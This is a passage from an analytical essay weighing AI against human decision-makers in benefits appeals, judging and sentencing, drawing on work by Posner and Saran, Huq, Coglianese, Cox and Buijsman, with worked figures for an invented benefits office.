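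The best-known tests of language models as judges support this. In *Judge AI* (2025), the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to US federal judges, varying whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent favoured him. Sympathy affected the judges more than precedent did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o. In a 2026 follow-up on a car accident, Posner and Saran reported that a later model, GPT-5, reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case.

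Posner and Saran are cautious about concluding that the models are better judges, because judges may depart from a rule when following it would be unjust. Each experiment also used a single invented case that came with the relevant law. In a real appeal, a claimant may not know which fact or statute helps her.

Strict rule-following would help in an appeal like Carney's, where the office had broken the law. It would help less when a carer loses her benefit for earning £3 over a limit in one week, if the statute really requires that. A human tribunal might have no power to help her either, but its members could say publicly that the limit produces absurd results, and legislators sometimes listen. A machine could make the same criticism, but an office that received thousands of these a year would find them easy to ignore.

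Crootof has a related worry about what she calls technological-legal lock-in. Judges adapt old rules to new circumstances case by case, but when officials turn a rule into code, they give it a new kind of permanence, and the law may stop changing. Some of her 2019 argument is dated because it treats AI as brittle software that can apply only unambiguous rules, but her point about permanence does not depend on how capable the machine is. An office can edit a line of instructions in an afternoon, far faster than it could retrain fifteen officers, but someone has to want to. If no appeal reaches a person, fewer people in the office will learn that the line needs editing.

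Even a machine that recognised an unlawful rule would achieve no more than Carney's rulings did unless the office had a duty to respond. An automated reviewer would need somewhere to send objections it can't resolve, such as a named official who has to reply within a month and publish the reply.

### Do people think a machine's ruling is fair?

If people distrust an automated reviewer, they will file fewer appeals, which would undo the gain from easy access. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave a more interpretable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did neither.

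People who preferred the human judge mostly thought she would be more accurate and would consider the case more thoroughly. They were much less concerned that an AI judge would deny them their say or fail to understand their point of view. If that is right, part of the preference for humans rests on a belief about accuracy that may be out of date, and that part should weaken as people learn how the two compare. The finding also fits poorly with Susienka's view that people want someone who appreciates what a decision means for them, though an online participant judging a stranger's imaginary case may care less about that than someone about to lose her home.

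More recent work has looked at decisions that involve both humans and machines. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) asked Americans about judges who used AI tools in bail and sentencing, and found that people thought judges more legitimate when they relied on their own expertise. An earlier study by Martin and Waldman, which Crootof cites, found that legitimacy fell as AI became more involved in a decision, but that telling people about the automation, or adding human oversight, removed this effect. That last result is a reason to be wary of using public opinion as a guide, because if the mention of a human overseer is enough to reassure people, a nominal reviewer will reassure them as well as a real one.

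*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed imaginary systems that diagnosed strokes, screened job applicants, scored credit and helped the police. They expected AI to apply rigid criteria competently but to be bad at subjective or morally complex judgments. The researchers, several of them Google employees, coined the term *negotiability* for what participants felt was missing, the chance to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. The wish for this chance is easier to bring out in interviews and discussions than to capture on a rating scale.

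The workshops had 60 participants and no control group, so they show that some people have this wish but not how common it is. They also took place in late 2019, before most people had argued with a chatbot, and a claimant who has since persuaded an airline's software to give a refund might now think machines are too easy to negotiate with. The wish is still reasonable, because a woman whose landlord takes cash and writes no receipts needs someone willing to accept an unusual kind of proof. But if officers can bend the criteria, claimants who negotiate well will get more.

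### Who still gets a human?

Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* describes how elites avoid AI systems that in theory apply to everyone. For example, when an American family uses public insurance for a child's mental health care, a predictive system may flag the family for possible mistreatment, while a family that pays a private therapist never enters the data. She finds the same division in legal services, where well-off litigants hire lawyers and others make do with software, and on social media, where states and prominent users escape crude automated moderation.

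Facebook's cross-check programme, which the Wall Street Journal exposed in 2021, is a clear case of a company rationing human review by fame. It covered at least 5.8 million high-profile users in 2020. The company exempted some of them from its rules and held back action against others until staff could review their posts, which often never happened. It took down ordinary users' posts without waiting for such a review.

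Lévesque accepts that some AI is beneficial and that people who can't get it lose out. This complicates her argument when an office's software is more accurate than its officers, since a claimant who insists on a human may then get a worse first decision. But on appeal, the table suggests that a careful human corrects far more mistakes than a copy of the first system does. Human attention is therefore most valuable at the appeal stage, so unequal access to it does the most harm there.

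An office might offer both, with the machine hearing every appeal immediately and a human hearing those who are still unhappy. In the case where appeals increase fivefold, suppose that a quarter of the 1,600 wrongly refused people who lose to the machine ask for a human, and so do a tenth of the rightly refused. The human reviewer would have about 875 files, fewer than before, and about 3,370 errors would remain, fewer than with either the human at the old appeal rates or the machine alone.

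But that leaves 1,200 people whom the machine wrongly turned away and who gave up. They are unlikely to be a random selection, because people with a lawyer, a patient relative or good English are more likely to press on than people who are ill or working two jobs. Robodebt worked in much the same way. The department gave in to Madeleine Masterton once she sued, but kept collecting from people who did not. Fear of a penalty could also deter appeals. By Maynard's count, YouTube suspended about 1.5 million users in six months for filing plainly unfounded complaints, and a claimant who feared something similar might not risk asking twice.

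The office could avoid much of this by using the contents of each file to decide which cases go to the human reviewer. It would send her every case in which the claimant supplied new evidence that needs judgment, two separately built systems disagreed, or the claimant objected to the rule itself. Claimants would not have to know the right words to ask for her. This would cost more than waiting for people to insist, because she would also have to read the cases of most people who now give up.

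## How much accuracy accountability is worth

If the benefits office sends more files to human reviewers, it has to pay some additional salaries. If officers decide every claim, other claimants are harmed, because the officers wrongly refuse twice as many people as the AI system does. The fifth premise of the accountability argument, that the gain in accountability is worth the accuracy lost, is therefore much easier to defend when humans review decisions than when they make them. Some critics reject the premise in both cases.

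### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) points out that people shape every machine decision by choosing the training data and the outcome to predict. Someone who demands a human decision must therefore want human judgment specifically after the machine has classified her. Huq considers four grounds for insisting on that timing and concludes that none supports a general right to a human decision.

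Accuracy is the ground he rejects most easily. American courts promise only a procedure that keeps errors across all cases to an acceptable level, not a correct decision in each case. Where there is plenty of past data, machines often err less than people. A study he cites estimated that machine forecasts could cut the share of released domestic violence defendants who reoffend from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. He takes seriously the risk that machine errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but people can distribute their errors just as unfairly and make more of them.

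The interests of the person affected look more promising, because she may want to take part in the decision or offer reasons of her own. Defenders often add that a human decision respects her dignity. Huq replies that facing a human can be the greater indignity. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who judges her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Huq mentions the therapy chatbot Woebot, whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The person affected may also hope that a human will show mercy, but he argues that nobody can have a right to mercy because it is discretionary.

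Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq grants this is troubling but thinks human reviewers would make more mistakes than they corrected. When probation officers overrode risk-assessment tools, their predictions became less accurate. He expects the same problem even if only people who received an unfavorable decision could ask for review. The better-off would appeal more often, some applicants would lie, and money paid to the wrong person could have gone to someone in need. He thinks Taylor was owed a better system rather than a human reviewer.

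The reviewer in the invented benefits office corrected 300 wrongful refusals and wrongly reversed 48 sound decisions. To do more harm than good by a simple count of errors, she would have had to reverse more than 300 of the 960 sound decisions that people appealed, or nearly a third. Some reviewers may be that bad, so an office should measure their errors. But the probation studies don't settle the matter, because those officers were predicting behaviour, whereas a benefits reviewer is often checking whether a date is right. Huq also argues that new facts seldom matter where the law is a fixed rule, such as a speed limit. But a fixed rule gives the wrong result when somebody applies it to false facts, and Taylor's trouble was a false record.

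His third ground is the quality of the state's reasoning. He adds trial judges' rulings on objections to evidence and much legislation to the earlier examples of unexplained decisions, which included police stops and refusals to hear an appeal. A state that had to justify everything properly could not function. He also thinks machine decisions do rest on reasons, which the designers supplied in advance.

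People also object that a machine treats them as members of a group. Huq finds this persuasive only in a narrow class of cases, and uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to explain which. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes on that basis that the screen is blue now, while a friend in the room sees that it is. If the screen had been red, only the friend's belief would have changed. Group statistics are like the owner's evidence. They may be good enough for predicting what someone will do, but punishing people on that basis gives them no reason to behave well, since the evidence against them would be the same if they had behaved well.

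Finally, human decisions might benefit society because they slow down the use of state power and let the law develop from case to case. Huq sympathises, but doubts that individuals exercising a right one at a time could bring about these benefits, and thinks regulators and auditors are better placed to do so. That is a reasonable point about individual rights, but it leaves open whether an institution should employ human decision-makers to get these benefits.

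He proposes a *right to a well-calibrated machine decision*, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail for later. He would exclude decisions for which there is too little data or no measurable outcome to predict, and decisions with an ethical component, which would include much of what criminal courts do.

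### A right to a better decision, and Flint's water pipes

In a 2024 essay on Huq for The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese renamed the proposal a right to a better decision. He argues that if a machine does better in the ways that matter, there is at least a presumption against giving anyone a right to the worse human decision. He expects many people would prefer an automated ruling to waiting years for an official's, and that some may one day claim a right to a machine decision. As evidence that people like such systems, he reports that eBay customers who used its dispute tool were more inclined to return than those who never had a dispute. But frequent shoppers are probably more likely both to have a dispute and to return, so the comparison is weak evidence that customers liked the tool.

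After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, the city used machine learning to predict which homes had defective pipes. According to Huq, the tool was highly effective, but in 2018 the city dropped it under community pressure and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate.

Residents had good reason to distrust the authorities, who had assured them that the water was safe when it wasn't. But the switch harmed families whose lead pipes stayed in the ground while crews dug up safe ones elsewhere. The residents' demand for an answer was fair, and the city could have met it while keeping the model's order of work, by sending someone to explain it on each street and letting any worried household ask for an inspection.

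Nearly everyone in Flint wanted the lead gone as soon as possible, so it was easy to say what made one decision about the pipes better than another. This is often harder to say for decisions about people.

### What if nobody is sure what "better" means?

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, argues that Huq and Coglianese overlook *normative uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. Even if a self-driving car could predict exactly whom it would hit by swerving, its designers might not know whether it should swerve. Normative uncertainty differs from disagreement because one person can be uncertain on her own. It also differs from the technical problem of making a machine do what its designers want, because the designers don't know what they want.

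Engineers usually deal with this by picking the most plausible rule and building it into the system. Cox considers this irrational, and her examples about judges carry over to the benefits office. Suppose the law requires six months' residence, and lawyers can't agree whether time in a women's refuge counts. The office may choose whether to pay such a claimant under the strict reading, but must pay her under the generous one. Paying her is right under either reading, so a system that follows the strict reading and refuses her risks a mistake it could avoid by paying.

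The stakes may also differ between the readings. Suppose the strict reading forbids payment and lawyers are 90 per cent sure that reading is correct. If they are right, paying her is a small mistake, scored as 1. If they are wrong, refusing her is a grave one, say 50. Paying then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while refusing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. A system with the strict reading built in would refuse her and everyone in her position. Cox warns that real theories may share no scale for comparing mistakes, and says nobody has a general solution.

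Her argument does not clearly favour human officers. An officer whose manual contains the strict reading would refuse the same women, and fifteen officers without a manual might treat them fifteen different ways. Designers could try to build a system that weighs both readings, though she thinks current machines don't do this in any principled way. She also doubts that human explanations are better, since a conscientious judge who weighs rival theories often leaves that weighing out of her opinion.

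The objection also does not apply to most of the office's errors. A woman who has plainly lived in the area for seven months is entitled to her benefit on every reading, so refusing her is a mistake. But where nobody knows what a correct decision would be, a claim that the machine is 96 per cent accurate can only mean that it agrees that often with whoever wrote the answer key. Cox suggests asking how much to decide at once, which she calls the *scope of choice*. Choosing a human leaves more room to decide each case as it arises than choosing a machine does.

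Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, not in the same way with the bias removed. They argue that machines rely too much on what can be quantified and miss emotional and moral considerations that matter when the decision is about a person. This is a stronger criticism of a risk score than of a current language model, which can read a claimant's letter about why she left her husband. It still applies to how offices measure accuracy, because a test that compares payments with the rules doesn't measure whether anyone took her circumstances seriously. Solove and Matsumi also think that people review machine output badly, so their essay gives little support to adding a human reviewer as a solution.

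### Accuracy today and accuracy in ten years

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, challenges the critics on their own terms by arguing that even someone who cares only about results should look at the final decisions people and software make together, and at how those decisions change over time.

He starts with people who take advice from an AI system. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their minds. They were right in 53.9 per cent of cases, while people without the system were right in 55.5 per cent. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with a system that was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those with one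 that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. These results suggest that a better system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. But they count at least as much against having a human decide with AI advice as against the AI, since the hotel system would have done far better alone.

His second reason is that institutions improve by finding out why they made mistakes. If a claimant can't find out why she was refused, she can't point out faulty reasoning, so the office repeats it. An office should therefore compare the AI system and the officers over years instead of on the day it buys the system.

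Suppose the officers learn from being questioned, so that their wrongful refusals fall by a tenth every year from 8,000, while the AI system's stay at 4,000. The officers would make fewer wrongful refusals than the system from the eighth year, but their cumulative total would not fall below the system's until the seventeenth. That is a long time to ask claimants to wait, and the assumption is generous to the officers. An AI system can improve too. In the student loans example, one good investigation removed a quarter of its errors.

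The office can therefore get the long-run benefit of accountability without a human deciding each case, if people hear appeals and an official must find out why appeals succeed. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, nobody can object to it on the basis of its results.

### The price of a deciding human

If each of the 4,000 additional people whom the officers wrongly refuse loses £3,000, together they lose £12 million a year before any appeals. A human reviewer adds no wrongful refusals and costs only a salary and some mistaken payments.

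Claimants who are approved seldom want to question anybody, so the people who gain from a human decision are mostly those who are refused. The AI system refuses 20,000 people, 4,000 of them wrongly. Human officers would refuse the same 16,000 who aren't entitled and 8,000 who are, for a total of 24,000. So for each additional person wrongly refused, six refused people would get a human decision. Anyone who defends human decision-makers has to believe this is worthwhile, even though the office could use the AI system and have a reviewer look at the case of anyone who asked.

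Entitled claimants can also consider this trade-off before they apply. There are 84,000 of them, so each has about a 1 in 10 chance of being wrongly refused by an officer and a 1 in 21 chance with the AI system. Some might accept the higher risk to have a person decide. If the office told applicants both figures and 5,000 chose an officer, about 400 of them would be wrongly refused instead of 200, and all the extra errors would fall on people who had accepted the risk. Offering this choice is much easier to justify than requiring officers for everyone, since a requirement exposes some people to a higher risk of wrongful refusal for the sake of accountability that others wanted.

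A defender might answer that we often accept less accuracy to treat a person properly. Courts exclude evidence obtained by torture even when it is true, and the standard of reasonable doubt lets many guilty people go free. These are real precedents, but they protect people from the state's power to punish, and the public as a whole bears most of the resulting harm. In the benefits office, the harm falls on other poor claimants, who have as strong a claim on the office as the person who wants to be heard. If the accountability argument rests on citizens' right to govern themselves, citizens could still vote to have officers decide, but they ought to see the figure of 4,000 first.

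The best reason to accept less accurate decisions from officers is that they can protect against a fault that affects everybody at once. Fifteen officers make somewhat different mistakes, whereas a single system can apply the same unlawful rule to an entire country, as Robodebt did. Suppose that a failure of the AI system would wrongly refuse 40,000 people in a year, and that having officers decide would always prevent it. Officers would then prevent as many errors as they add if such a failure had a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, which is not absurd for a badly run department. But officers who decided a few hundred randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the system's answer should notice a fault of that size within weeks, with a small fraction of the loss in accuracy. And officers who followed unlawful instructions would not prevent the failure.

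The accuracy lost by having officers decide also changes whenever the software improves. If the AI system got 7.9 per cent of claims wrong, having officers decide would lead to only 100 additional wrongful refusals a year, which many people might accept. If it got 1 per cent wrong, there would be 7,000. A legislature that requires a human to decide should therefore set a date to review the figures.

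### Four decisions

How much accuracy is worth giving up for accountability depends on the size of the accuracy gap, how far people disagree about the values involved, how coercive the decision is, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. Contested values and coercion favour a human decision. Irreversible harm makes errors worse, whoever makes them, so it favours both using the most accurate method and involving a human before the decision takes effect.

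| Decision | Contested values | Coercion | Can someone undo a mistake? | Accuracy gap in the AI's favour | Human role that seems justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fine | Few | Mild | Yes, with a refund | Probably small | Reviewer on request |
| Cancer scan | Few in reading the scan, many in choosing treatment | None | Often not | Depends on the system and clinic | Whichever role helps to find the most cancers without too many false alarms |
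| Benefit refusal | Some | Indirect, through hardship | Partly | Large in the invented office | Reviewer, preferably before a refusal takes effect |
| Prison sentence | Many | Severe | No | No agreed measure | Deciding human |

A *parking fine* is the easiest case. The rule is fixed, a camera can record the car and the time, and mistakes are easy to correct. Even if the camera were no more accurate than a warden, it would be hard to justify paying someone to decide each fine. But a driver who stopped because her passenger was having a seizure still needs a person to write to, since the rule's authors may not have anticipated her situation. If the council adds penalties or sends bailiffs while she waits for a reply, the case becomes more like the benefit refusal.

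Everyone wants the same thing from a cancer scan. A patient whose cancer went undetected would probably get little comfort from questioning the radiologist who missed it. If a system working alone found more cancers with no more false alarms than a system plus a radiologist, keeping the radiologist for the sake of accountability would be wrong. Current evidence doesn't require that choice. Buijsman describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and either could send the woman for more tests. This took much less work than using the usual two radiologists and found more cancers. Someone still has to decide how many needless follow-up tests are acceptable for each cancer found, and the head of the screening programme can answer for that. Differences in values matter more when a woman has to choose a treatment, and she then needs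 a doctor she can talk to.

A *benefit refusal* falls in between. The rules settle most claims but not all, and back payment can't restore a lost home. Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who decide them without using the software. This arrangement resembles the Californian and Arizonan rules on medical refusals, and it would suit the benefits office for the same reasons if officers had time to read the 20,000 files.

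A *prison sentence* is the strongest case for having a human decide. Judges have to weigh punishment, deterrence, the prisoner's chances of reform and sometimes mercy, and there is no agreed correct sentence to measure accuracy against. An AI system might well predict reoffending better than a judge, but its prediction concerns what people like the defendant tend to do, while the sentence is partly a response to what he did. Huq excludes ethical judgments from the decisions he would give to machines, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in whether someone can safely stay out of prison under supervision. Cox notes that language models can now imitate moral reasoning, so Huq's exception may not last if it rests only on what machines can't do. The accountability argument gives the exception a firmer basis, since the defendant can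 reasonably expect the person who takes away years of his life to do so in open court and to sign the reasons.

Human sentencing has drawbacks too, though nobody can express them as an error rate. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. A study that Huq cites found that differences between judges then doubled, and that a defendant assigned a harsh judge might get six months more. Differences are not always mistakes, but it is hard to tell a prisoner that he is serving six extra months because of which judge he got. A court could reduce the problem by having software compare each proposed sentence with those in similar cases, and requiring the judge to explain any large departure before imposing the sentence.
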